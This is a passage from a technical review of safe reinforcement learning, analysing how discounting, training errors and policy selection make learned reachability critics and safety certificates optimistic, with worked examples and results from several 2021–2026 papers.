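With the discount, each update shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so the equation has only one solution, which approaches the optimal safety value as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the discount, while *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the way it enters the equation ad hoc. Fisac and colleagues developed the equation to apply reachability analysis to systems too large for the standard solvers, and it is still in common use.

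The discount also changes the error from pessimistic to optimistic. Without it, every solution V lies at or below the true value. V(s) can't exceed g(s), and some action leads to a state whose value is at least V(s), so a policy that keeps choosing such actions keeps the margin at V(s) or above forever. The discount removes the false solutions, but it also mixes some of the present margin into the right-hand side. That margin is never lower than the minimum it partly replaces, so the one remaining solution lies at or above the true value.

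### What the discount hides

Suppose the margin is +1 until a violation that no action can prevent, n steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The true safety value is −1 all along. In the discounted equation, the value is −1 at the violation, and each step further back gives

Vₙ = (1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁.

The gap between V and 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by the factor γ with each step, so

Vₙ = 1 − 2γⁿ.

At γ = 0.99, this is −0.01 at 68 steps and just above zero at 69. Under an exact solution of the equation, a state that is certain to lead to a violation therefore counts as safe if the violation is 69 or more steps away.

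| γ | Nearest violation that the exact solution misses | Time at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 0.14 seconds |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 14 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 2.3 minutes |

Raising γ reduces the bias but slows learning. The first column of step counts also gives the number of full updates guaranteed to halve the distance to the solution, because both come from solving γⁿ = ½.

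The horizon also depends on the depth of the violation. If the margin is a before the violation and −b after it, then V = a − (a + b)γⁿ. With a = 1 and γ = 0.99, the exact solution misses violations from 10 steps away when b = 0.1, compared with 69 steps when b = 1. Only the sign of g matters for safety, so a designer can make shallow violations count for more. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) does this by setting the margin to −0.5 for every violation, however small, in a task where a simulated running robot must stay below a speed limit.

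*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) uses a discounted value that can be interpreted as the probability that an episode ends before any violation, if it ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. If a violation is certain to occur in n steps, this probability is 1 − γⁿ, so the threshold V = 0 in the example corresponds to a probability of one half. A critic with a zero threshold therefore accepts a state where violation is certain if the hypothetical episode will probably end first.

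Such a value also can't distinguish a distant violation from an unlikely one. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) make this point about a similar risk estimate in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of an immediate violation and a certain violation 458 steps away both give a risk of 0.01.

The bias goes the other way if the task includes reaching a goal. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any discount then underestimates the set of states from which the system can reach the goal safely. Discounting gives distant events less weight, so it understates the danger of a distant crash when the task is only to avoid crashing, and the value of a distant success when the task is to reach a goal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value that is positive exactly when the policy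 can reach a known safe set without a violation, and proves that discounting doesn't change which states have a positive value. A network would still have to distinguish small positive values from zero, since at a discount of 0.99, a certain arrival in 500 steps has a value of only 0.007.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) instead fixes a time limit and learns values backwards from the end. This needs no discount, but the values don't cover violations after the time limit.

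### Errors from training

A trained critic solves even the discounted equation only approximately. Its target for a state uses its own estimate for the next state (*bootstrapping*), so errors spread from state to state. The minimum in the equation limits optimistic errors because no target can exceed g(s), so unsafe states always get negative targets. At an irrecoverable state, however, g(s) is not yet negative, and an optimistic estimate for the next state can pass into the target almost unchanged.

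Random errors in the value estimates bias the training target. Taking the minimum of g(s) and a noisy estimate lowers the target on average, while taking the maximum over several noisy estimates raises it. For 20 equally good actions with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.1, the highest estimate is on average 0.19 too high. Just past the point where a crash becomes unavoidable, the current margin g(s) may still be large, so the minimum does little to reduce overestimates and the upward bias should be the larger of the two.

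As with one-step hinge losses, each update propagates information about a crash back by only one step. Until that information reaches a state, the state's estimate depends on the network's starting values and on g(s), which appears in every target. An irrecoverable state with a good present margin therefore tends to look safe early in training.

Where data near the boundary are sparse, the network generalizes from the surrounding data, so its estimates can be too high or too low. During joint training, however, the policy causes fewer violations as it improves, so the replay data become mostly safe and the estimates drift upwards. For this reason, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) keep unsafe examples in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. Too large a share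 would push the estimates down.

The maximum over actions also introduces error. A program can't try every action when actions are continuous, so many methods train a *backup actor*, a second policy that proposes the safest action. If the actor misses that action, the target is too low. But because it is trained to find actions with high critic values, it also finds actions whose values the critic overestimates, which makes the target too high.

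Li and colleagues replace the backup actor with sampling. They take one action from the policy, add seven random variations of it, and use the highest critic value among the eight. For a fixed critic, this value can't exceed the critic's maximum over all actions. They note that the guarantee doesn't extend to a critic trained on such estimates, which can err too high or too low.

In a quadrotor task, they also tried eight samples directly from the policy, without the variations. Three of 500 test episodes had a violation, compared with none for a single sample. They suggest that choosing the best of several samples makes the estimate optimistic. This is plausible, but three episodes are weak evidence, and the trend was the opposite with variations of the default size. In that case, 11 episodes had violations with eight candidates and none did with 32.

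### How a policy selects optimistic errors

Suppose 20 actions are available in some state, all unsafe with a true safety value of −0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The critic wrongly rates an action safe if its error exceeds +0.1, which happens with probability 16%. The probability that it wrongly rates at least one of the 20 safe is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. A policy that may choose any action rated safe will therefore almost always find an unsafe action it is allowed to take.

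Reward makes this worse. Suppose that ten safe actions have a true value of +0.1, and ten unsafe actions have a true value of −0.1 but higher rewards. The critic misclassifies only 16% of the actions, but the policy takes the action with the highest reward among those the critic accepts. It therefore chooses an unsafe action whenever the critic accepts at least one, which happens with probability 82%. This *selection effect* doesn't require the critic to be optimistic on average, since its errors in this example have a mean of zero.

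Correlated errors lower the probability that at least one of the 20 unsafe actions passes. It falls from 97% to 65% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and to 16% if all 20 errors are identical. Networks are fairly smooth, so their errors for similar actions are probably strongly correlated, and 20 similar actions give far fewer than 20 independent chances for one to pass.

But when correlated errors do occur, they are harder to escape. If the errors are identical, all 20 actions look safe at once. Errors also tend to be similar in neighbouring states, so the critic may keep rating unsafe actions as safe for many steps. With independent errors, there is at least some chance at each step that the critic will rate every action unsafe and trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

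A learned model of the environment has a similar weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds that if the set of possible policies is rich enough, some policies can always exploit its errors. The paper also finds conditions that rule out a looser definition of exploitation, and suggests that small, rare errors are unlikely to matter in practice. Its theorems are about predictions of what happens next and don't cover safety critics.

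The problem began to matter in practice for safety values when researchers combined them with rewards. The 2019 method learned only the safest policy. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use a learned safety value as a constraint on a policy that maximises reward. They estimate the value of the *current* policy, which satisfies V(s) = min(g(s), V(s′)) with s′ chosen by that policy, so there is no maximum over actions. A second network gives each state a multiplier that sets how much safety counts in the policy's objective. The multiplier rises while the state's safety value is negative and falls while it is positive.

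Yu and colleagues prove that this process converges to a local optimum. The proof relies on updating the parts at different speeds, which raises the same questions about update order as feasible policy iteration, a later method. If the critic rates a state as safer than it is, the multiplier falls and the policy is trained mainly to increase reward.

Li and colleagues may have observed this when they ran a version of the method on the speed-limit task. In two of five training runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the policy then exceeded the limit at almost every step. An optimistic critic would explain these failures, but Li and colleagues don't report the critic's values in those runs. They also used a third of the training steps in the method's reference settings, although they retuned the method for the shorter training.

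Learning the reachability value before the policy avoids training each against a changing version of the other. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) learns the value from recorded driving at the limits of tyre grip, then uses it as the cost in policy training. The paper reports larger safety margins than the baselines in simulation and with a real vehicle. But the recordings may not cover the states that the new policy reaches.

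### Margins and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to accept an action only if its estimated value exceeds zero by some margin. Let Q*(s, a) be the true safety value of taking action a in state s and then acting as safely as possible, and let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate. Li and colleagues prove that if the two differ by at most ε wherever their method evaluates the critic, then Q(s, a) ≥ ε implies Q*(s, a) ≥ 0. This follows because the true value is at least the estimate minus ε.

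The premise is hard to satisfy because ε has to cover the largest error at any state and action the method evaluates, and training the policy keeps changing which states and actions those are. ε also has to include the discount bias, because Q* is the undiscounted value.

Li and colleagues keep the threshold at zero in their experiments instead of applying the margin. They train a *diffusion policy*, which produces an action by removing noise from a random one in several steps. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward where the critic rates both state and action safe, and towards higher safety values where it rates the state irrecoverable. On the speed-limit task, the policy broke the limit in 0.0 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 8 to 392 for the four other methods. On the quadrotor task with the default settings, 2.2% of test episodes still had a violation. A zero threshold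 can evidently work well, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

An *ensemble* is a group of critics with different random starting weights. A method can average their estimates or use the lowest. The next table applies these options to the earlier example, where an unsafe action has a true value of −0.1 and a safe one +0.1, assuming all errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an action | A given unsafe action passes | At least one of 20 unsafe actions passes | A given safe action passes |
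|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, threshold 0 | 16% | 97% | 84% |
| One critic, threshold 0.2 | 0.1% | 3% | 16% |
| Average of five critics, threshold 0 | 1.3% | 23% | 99% |
| Lowest of five critics, threshold 0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 42% |

Using either the higher threshold or the lowest value from five critics nearly eliminates the selection effect, but also rejects most safe actions. Averaging rejects almost no safe actions, but leaves a 23% chance that an unsafe action gets through.

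The numbers in the ensemble rows depend heavily on the critics' errors being independent. If all five critics make the same error, both rows revert to the first row's numbers. Critics trained on the same replay data lack data in the same regions, so they may well have the same wrong value there, where a policy can do the most damage.

Ju and colleagues combine several of these ideas by averaging the most pessimistic members of an ensemble and requiring a positive margin. In simulations with disturbances, a four-legged robot trained with their method fell less often than one trained with the standard method. Their method also includes a filter that corrects actions and a loss that discourages the policy from needing corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble. Simsir and colleagues use the plain average of their critics and subtract the estimated risk from the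 reward instead of forbidding actions.

### A separate actor for safety

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a backup actor network to search for the safest action and supply the critic's targets. A separate task policy learns only from reward. A filter network between the task policy and the robot is trained to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the action's critic value above a margin.

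This division keeps the reward out of the critic's targets, since the backup actor chooses the action in the target. The task policy can still learn which dangerous actions get through the filter, so the selection effect remains. The backup actor helps indirectly by controlling the robot in some training runs, which adds the outcomes of its own actions to the critic's replay data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts on a *double integrator*, a point on a line that a controller can accelerate in either direction. The point must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so reward and safety conflict. The table gives averages over three training runs, and its safety figures include only starting states from which safe control is possible.

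| Version | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal safe controller, computed exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
| Full method | −220.6 | 100% |
| New task policy trained with a frozen filter | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| No training runs by the backup actor | −221.6 | 83.9% |
| Filter trained with a quarter of the safety penalty | −208.2 | 0.01% |

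The frozen-filter experiment is close to the one missing from the work on barrier certificates. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy to maximize reward through it. If the filter had large exploitable errors, training would have rewarded the policy for exploiting them, yet the policy was safe in 99.98% of episodes. In a second task, a simulated car driving in circles, it was safe in every episode. The policies that had not trained through the filter were less safe in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these policies propose more unsafe actions, which fill the replay data and make a good filter harder to learn.

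This is good evidence that a policy doesn't always find a way to exploit a learned critic, at least in small systems. The test was fairly mild, though, because the filter had been trained alongside an earlier policy that pursued the same reward. Training had already had a chance to correct errors in the states this reward leads to. A new reward would lead the policy to other states, where errors may remain.

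The last two rows are less reassuring. Without the backup actor's runs, the standard deviation across the three training runs was 28 percentage points, which is consistent with two perfect runs and one in which only about half of the episodes were safe. With the weak penalty, the policy earned more reward than the best possible safe controller because it crossed the boundary in nearly every episode. The critic in that version may have been accurate, since a policy can exploit a filter that compromises between safety and the proposed action even when the critic has no errors.

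The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With the filter, the robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, compared with 80% without it, and kept 97% of its unfiltered return. When the robot received a push at the start of each episode, the filtered version was safe in 85% of episodes. It is unknown how many of the others could have been safe. Zhang and colleagues state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of the discount and learning errors.

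### Longer backups

A target for the safety value can look more than one step ahead, as the multi-step invariance loss does. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a random number of steps n, takes the lowest margin over those steps, and compares it with the critic's estimate for the state reached. The average of n is 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The target includes the critic's estimate only with probability δⁿ, where δ is a second constant below 1. This makes the update a contraction without an explicit discount.

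The exact solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1. For any smaller λ it is still optimistic, as the proof by Chen and colleagues shows. In the earlier example with margins of +1 and −1, it works out as

Vₙ = 1 − 2 [ (1 − δ)λⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − λ)δⁿ⁺¹ ] / (λ − δ).

With λ = 0 this is 1 − 2δⁿ, the same as before with δ in place of γ.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated humanoid robot after random disturbances. With the ordinary discounted equation, the critic rated as safe 49% of the states from which the robot went on to lose its balance. The table gives the results for their method and two values calculated from their equations: the distance from which the exact solution misses a violation in the example, and the factor by which each full update is guaranteed to shrink errors.

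| λ | δ | Nearest missed violation | Error factor per update | Failing states rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.99 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 70 steps | 0.98 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 70 steps | 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 90 steps | 0.83 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 167 steps | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The improvement from 49% to 0.2% could come from a smaller bias or from faster learning. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a one-step target (λ = 0) with δ = 0.99 ignores the next state's value 1% of the time. On average, this is exactly the discounted equation with γ = 0.99, so the two should have similar error rates. Chen and colleagues instead describe the λ = 0 version as the one-step method without a discount. If it had no discount, its poor result would show that one-step updates are the problem.

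The second and third rows separate the causes better. Swapping λ and δ leaves the formula for Vₙ unchanged, so both versions have the same bias in the example, but the errors shrink much faster in the third row. The error rate there is 18% instead of 32%, which suggests that slow learning causes part of the problem. The bias seems to cause the remaining 18%, which nearly disappears when δ rises to 0.99. Shallow violations may explain why the rate drops to 0.4% at λ = 0.95, which looks like too large a drop for a change from 70 to 90 steps. If the violation is a tenth as deep as the margin before it, the distance more than doubles, from 11 steps to 24.

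All training took place in simulation. On a real robot, the critic with λ = δ = 0.99 rated 20% of failing states safe in the balance task and 31% in a task with thrown balls, compared with 45% and 72% for the discounted equation. λ = 0.5 did slightly better in the real balance task, and Chen and colleagues suspect that long backups rely on predictable trajectories.

All these critics evaluate a fixed policy. No policy was trained against them, so an error rate of 0.2% on states from the fixed policy's runs doesn't predict how often a reward-seeking policy would find an error.

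### Is there a usable error bound?

Every margin needs a value for ε, and contraction theory provides one. Let r be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the two sides of the discounted equation when the trained critic is substituted into it. The critic then differs from the exact discounted solution by at most r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100r, so r = 0.01 allows an error as large as 1, the whole safety margin in the example.

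The threshold also has to cover the discount bias. A state with margin 1 that will slip just below zero in H steps has a discounted value of almost 1 − γᴴ. To exclude it, the threshold must be at least

1 − γᴴ + r/(1 − γ).

A higher γ reduces the bias but increases the second term. If violations can be 500 steps away, the best choice is γ ≈ 0.998, and even then r must be below about 0.0007 to keep the threshold under 1, the highest value any state has.

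Trained critics are probably far from this. Chen and colleagues' best critic had a mean squared error of 0.09 in the simulated balance task, so its typical error was about 0.3, although it got the sign right for nearly all failing states. Training also reduces the average mismatch on replay data, while r is the largest mismatch anywhere, so measuring r on samples gives only a lower limit.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know in general when a bound like ε holds. They describe learning an accurate critic from constantly changing data as an open challenge. None of the methods described here proves a bound for a trained critic that is small enough to use as a margin.

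A learned reachability value can differ widely from the true safety value and still satisfy the three certificate conditions, so a verifier can check those conditions directly without estimating ε.

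## What the order and speed of alternating updates can guarantee

Training can also limit errors by finishing the updates to one part before starting on the other, or by making one part learn much more slowly.

### Feasible policy iteration

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ideal case. A policy's *safe region* is the set of all states from which it never reaches an unsafe state, which is also the largest certified set it could have. Each round of the method has three steps:

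1. Compute how much reward the current policy earns from each state.
2. Compute the policy's safe region exactly.
3. Improve the policy. Inside the region, pick the action that earns the most reward among those that lead to another state in the region. Outside it, pick the safest action.

One measure of "safest" in the paper, with the sign reversed, is the score

D(s) = −γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps until the current policy reaches an unsafe state from s, and γ is again a discount factor just below 1. The score is zero in the safe region and negative outside it, and it is lowest where a violation is close. Outside the region, the improved policy picks the action whose next state has the highest score. This takes it into the region if any action can, and otherwise to a state where the old policy would last longest.

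If the car from the first example always brakes at half strength, it needs 21 metres to stop from 6 m/s, so being 20 metres away at that speed is outside the policy's safe region. One step of full braking takes the car to 14 metres and 4 m/s, where half braking needs only 10 metres. The improved policy therefore brakes harder at 20 metres and 6 m/s, and its safe region includes that state.

The region never shrinks, because the old region contains no unsafe states and the improved policy never leaves it. From any state in the old region, the improved policy moves to a state that is also in the old region, so by induction it stays there forever. Such a move is always possible because the old policy's action also keeps the system inside.

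Yang and colleagues prove more generally that no state's score falls. If the new policy chooses only the first action and the old policy chooses the rest, the score can't fall at any state, because the new policy picked that action for its score or, inside the region, kept the score at zero. The same holds when the new policy also chooses the second action, and so on until it chooses every action. A similar argument shows that reward never falls inside the old region.

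They also show that the largest gap to the best possible score shrinks by at least the factor γ per round. After k rounds, the policy therefore avoids a violation for at least k steps from every state that is neither unsafe nor irrecoverable. Because there are only finitely many policies, the process eventually reaches the largest possible safe region.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact evaluation. It doesn't depend much on the region being up to date. If training skipped step 2 for a few rounds and kept using an old region that was correct, every new policy would still have to stay inside that region and would be safe there, but the region would stop growing.

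### One wrong rating

Consider a system with states A, B, C and an unsafe state U. From A, the policy can go to B or C. From B it can only stay at B, and from C it can only go to U. The current policy goes from A to B, so its safe region is {A, B}.

Now suppose the safety critic wrongly rates C as safe, and moving to C gives more reward than moving to B. Step 3 then uses the region {A, B, C} and allows the move from A to C. The improved policy makes that move and reaches U one step later, so its safe region has shrunk to {B}.

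The proof fails because {A, B, C} was never invariant under any policy. One wrong rating can also remove many safe states from the region. If 1,000 other safe states all led to A, a wrong rating at a single state the old policy never visited would remove them too.

If the next evaluation is exact, A and C both get negative scores, and the policy then returns to B. With a learned critic, the error may come back once the policy avoids C and data from C become rare again. A pessimistic error does less harm here. If the critic rated B slightly unsafe and C correctly, B would still score higher and the policy would still go there.

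### The neural version

For continuous states, Yang and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks trained by gradient descent. The safety critic learns from replay data and is subject to all the sources of error described earlier. The method treats an action as safe if the next state's score is above −0.1. With the paper's discount of 0.99, the method would accept an action that makes a violation certain about 230 steps later, even if the critic were perfect.

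To keep the policy inside the region, its objective includes the term log(0.1 + D)/t, where D is the next state's score. The term falls without limit as D approaches −0.1. Because t grows during training, the term gradually comes to matter only very close to the boundary. In theory, a policy that starts inside the boundary stays inside, but in practice the term is applied only at sampled states and relies on the critic's estimates of D.

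The next table shows, for each of four control tasks, the share of test episodes with a violation. CPO, SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and a Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight adjusted automatically during training.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
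| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| SAC with a hand-designed barrier | 4.2% | 0% | 8.7% | 31.1% |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method also achieved 75% to 99% of the possible improvement over a random policy, with a long-horizon planning controller as the upper limit. But the test was small, since the reported percentages are consistent with grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task. With three training runs per task, zero violations would mean none in 45 to 72 episodes. In four robot navigation tasks, violations were near zero but not zero.

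Yang and colleagues also plot the region at several stages of training, and it grows steadily towards the largest possible region. But the plotted boundaries come from the critic, so they don't show where each intermediate policy was actually safe.

Two later methods also restrict how the policy may pursue reward. One of them, *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025), starts with a hand-designed barrier function and first trains a safety critic and a safe policy. It then improves the navigation reward through restricted policy updates while the safety critic keeps learning.

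When the gradient direction that raises reward conflicts with the one that lowers risk, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) removes the opposing part of each and combines the rest. The paper proves that every such update raises the expected reward and lowers the expected risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. In an emergency-braking task, the resulting policy was safe from every tested state and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average.

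The guarantee covers the average risk, not the risk at each state. If an update lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.2 at one starting state and raises it from 0 to 0.1 at another, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.15, but the second state is no longer in the safe region.

### A slow certificate

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, update all parts in the same run but at different speeds. With the sign reversed, their condition on the next state s′ is

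h(s′) > min( h(s) + η, 0 ),

where η is zero or a small positive number. From a certified state, the next state must also be certified. From any other state, h must rise by more than η or get above zero.

Let c(s) be the right-hand side minus the left, so that c(s) is positive where the condition fails. A single formula, called a *Lagrangian*, drives all the updates:

L = average over states of [ −R(s) + λ(s) c(s) ].

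R(s) is the expected future reward, and λ(s) is a multiplier for each state, like the one in Yu and colleagues' method.

- The policy learns fastest. It lowers L by earning more reward or reducing the penalised violations.
- The multipliers learn more slowly and raise L, which strengthens the penalty where the condition fails.
- The certificate learns slowest. It lowers L by changing h so that the remaining violations get smaller.

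This order separates the policy's errors from the certificate's. If some action meets the condition at s, the growing penalty should eventually make the policy choose it before the certificate has changed much. If no action does, λ(s) grows until it reaches a fixed cap. Ma and colleagues show that once the policy and multipliers have settled, L is the cap times the expected remaining violation, plus a constant. The certificate then learns only from violations that no action could have prevented. The joint hinge loss does not distinguish these from violations caused by the policy's errors.

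A slow certificate also gives the policy a nearly fixed target. If the best policy for the current certificate shifts by ε per update, and the trained policy closes a fraction a of the remaining gap each time, the gap settles at about ε/a. This is small if the certificate moves slowly enough. Game theorists call the slow part the leader and the fast part the follower. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to two parts of a reinforcement learner that has no certificate.

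The gap vanishes only if the ratio of the leader's learning rate to the follower's approaches zero. For example, the rates at update k could be 1/k^0.6 for the policy, 1/k^0.8 for the multipliers and 1/k for the certificate. After a million updates, the policy's rate would be about 250 times the certificate's.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Ma and colleagues prove that all three parts converge to a local optimum if the updates use such rates, the networks are smooth and the reward critic is fully trained. For the certificate, this optimum is a local minimum of the *expected* violation.

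A local minimum can be above zero, in which case the condition still fails somewhere and the certificate is invalid. As with the joint hinge loss, even a value of zero doesn't show that the condition holds at unsampled states, so the theorem doesn't establish it at every certified state.

In the braking-car example, the certificate's update can even move the certificate in the wrong direction. Let h = d − kv, starting from k = 1 as before, and set η to zero. The car cruises at 6 m/s, brakes fully from the line h = 0 and hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. The penalty at each state covers only the next step, so it doesn't encourage braking before the car reaches the line. From there on, no action can meet the condition, and all the multipliers reach their cap.

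Outside the certified set, each step's violation is the amount by which h falls. These amounts add up to −h at the wall, which is 3.5k. With the policy held fixed, a certificate update can reduce this sum by lowering k. But full braking meets the condition at 6 m/s only if k is at least 3. Lowering k also moves the line closer to the wall, so the next policy brakes even later. Updating the certificate more slowly doesn't change the direction of the update.

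The learning rates that Ma and colleagues used also depart from the theorem. They update the policy every 3 steps, the multipliers every 12 and the certificate every 24, and reduce most of the learning rates during training. Dividing each rate by its interval gives a rough speed per step, in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Part | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 100 | 3.3 |
| Multipliers | 4.2 | 4.2 |
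| Certificate | 3.3 | 0.4 |

At the start, the multipliers are barely faster than the certificate. At the end, they are slightly faster than the policy, which reverses the order the theorem requires. The optimiser also rescales the gradients, so the actual speeds may differ from these.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why networks that set a multiplier for each state tend to oscillate. The multipliers adjust late, so the penalty is first too weak and then too strong. The network spreads an excessive penalty to safe states nearby. When the policy starts visiting other states, the network can also lose the penalties for states that are still dangerous.

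Their method adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately and trains the multiplier network on explicit target values. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and report steadier training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also warns that training a policy jointly with reward and safety value functions can be unstable.

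### A certificate with three parameters

Ma and colleagues tested their method with a certificate that was not a neural network. With the sign reversed, it was

h = dⁿ − d_minⁿ + kḋ − σ,

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, d_min the smallest allowed distance and ḋ the rate at which the distance changes. Training adjusted only n, k and σ. The car's h = d − kv is a special case. They left neural certificates to future work.

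This method was tested in six environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks, with five training runs in each. It was the only method to reach zero violations in all six. Three standard constrained methods didn't reach zero in any. With hand-picked values of n, k and σ, the policy still had violations in the environments with larger obstacles. In tasks where the robot had to reach a goal, the safer policy earned less reward.

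Ma and colleagues also examined the certificate itself in a simpler obstacle-avoidance task. They divided the states and actions into a fine grid and tried every action at every state to find the states where no action meets the condition. They compared these states with the ones the robot visited from three sets of starting positions. They describe the overlap as "very small" but don't give a percentage.

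This is useful evidence that the robot rarely visited states where no action could satisfy the certificate's conditions. But the check tests only whether a suitable action exists, as for a control barrier function, not whether the policy chooses it. It also covers only visited states, so it would miss errors in other states that the next policy might reach.

In 100 simulated runs, 1% reached a state where no action met the condition after training, compared with 15% before training and 30% with the hand-picked values. None of these runs hit the obstacle. With a certificate that earlier work had designed to be valid everywhere, no runs reached such a state. Ma and colleagues suggest that the remaining 1% comes from a difference between training and test states, and note that their method makes only the sampled region feasible.

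They also used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the largest set of recoverable states numerically, and compared it with the certified sets in three two-dimensional slices. The hand-picked certificate included irrecoverable states, while the learned one lay entirely inside the recoverable set in all three slices. The learned certificate therefore avoids one serious error in those slices, but this doesn't show that its set is invariant, because a set of recoverable states need not be. In the four-state example, A is recoverable, but every action from A leads out of {A}, so {A} is not invariant.

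The small number of parameters probably helped. Ma and colleagues report that training lowered k, as in the car example, but also changed n and σ, and that the resulting certificate was better. The formula already includes the two quantities that matter most, distance and closing speed, and three parameters determine its value everywhere. Although it can be wrong over a large region, it can't have the small isolated errors that a policy might find in a neural network. The good results are therefore weak evidence of how a neural certificate would do under the same schedule.

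### Which part should be slow?

The two methods use opposite orders. Feasible policy iteration finishes computing the safe region before the policy moves again, while Ma and colleagues let the policy settle before the certificate moves much. (CRABS, the method in Luo and Ma's paper, also alternates, but depends on adversarial search to find violations.)

Updating the policy quickly is risky when the certificate is wrong in unfamiliar states. In the car example, violations between 2 and 4 m/s give a warning before collisions begin. If correcting the certificate takes 1,000 updates, the cruising speed must rise by no more than 0.002 m/s per update for the correction to come in time. This limit requires slow policy updates, but the schedule in the convergence theorem makes them ever faster relative to the certificate's.

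Some experimental evidence supports updating the policy slowly, though it doesn't involve certificates. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy as the slow leader and a model of the environment as the fast follower. In a simulated hopping task, the score collapsed to about 3.3 when both learning rates were 0.01. It was consistently high only when the model learned much faster than the policy, for example with a rate of 0.01 for the model and 0.0001 for the policy. Part of the collapse may have occurred because 0.01 is a high learning rate for a policy, whatever the model's rate.

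Small policy updates also help keep a certificate valid, because they are less likely to use up the slack in its condition. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, turn this idea into a guarantee for a barrier function given in advance. They measure the error of an imperfect dynamics model on runs of the current policy. A filter then requires the barrier condition to hold by a margin r that covers this error. This is circular, because a new margin changes the policy, which changes the runs and therefore the error.

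In one example, a state x must stay at or above zero. A positive control lowers x, but the model predicts that it raises x. The old policy uses a small negative control and is always safe. The margin measured on the old policy's runs then makes the filter require a large positive control, and the new policy leaves the safe set with probability one.

Their remedy is to enlarge the margin by a bound on how much the error can grow when the policy changes. Let q be a level that the error stays below with the desired probability on the current runs, and let κ bound how much the error can change per unit of change in the margin. The new margin r′ must satisfy

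r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.25, the smallest such margin is about 1.27 instead of 1.2. The new policy then has the desired probability of staying safe for a whole run, with high confidence in the measurements. If κ is below ⅓, the margins also settle close to a fixed value, apart from sampling error.

The basic bound on κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so it may be too large to be useful for long runs. The method also adjusts only one number and never changes h. A comparable guarantee for joint training would have to bound the effect of changes in both networks.

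### Convergence is not coverage

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a policy and a Lyapunov certificate together for robot arms. Their policy also learns fastest, but the certificate is second and the multiplier is slowest. Their theorem again proves convergence to a stationary point of an expected loss. They list five ways their program departs from the theorem's assumptions, including the use of replay data and a fourth learning speed.

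They treat convergence, model error and coverage of the state space as separate problems, and say that a certificate needs a guarantee for each before it is deployed.

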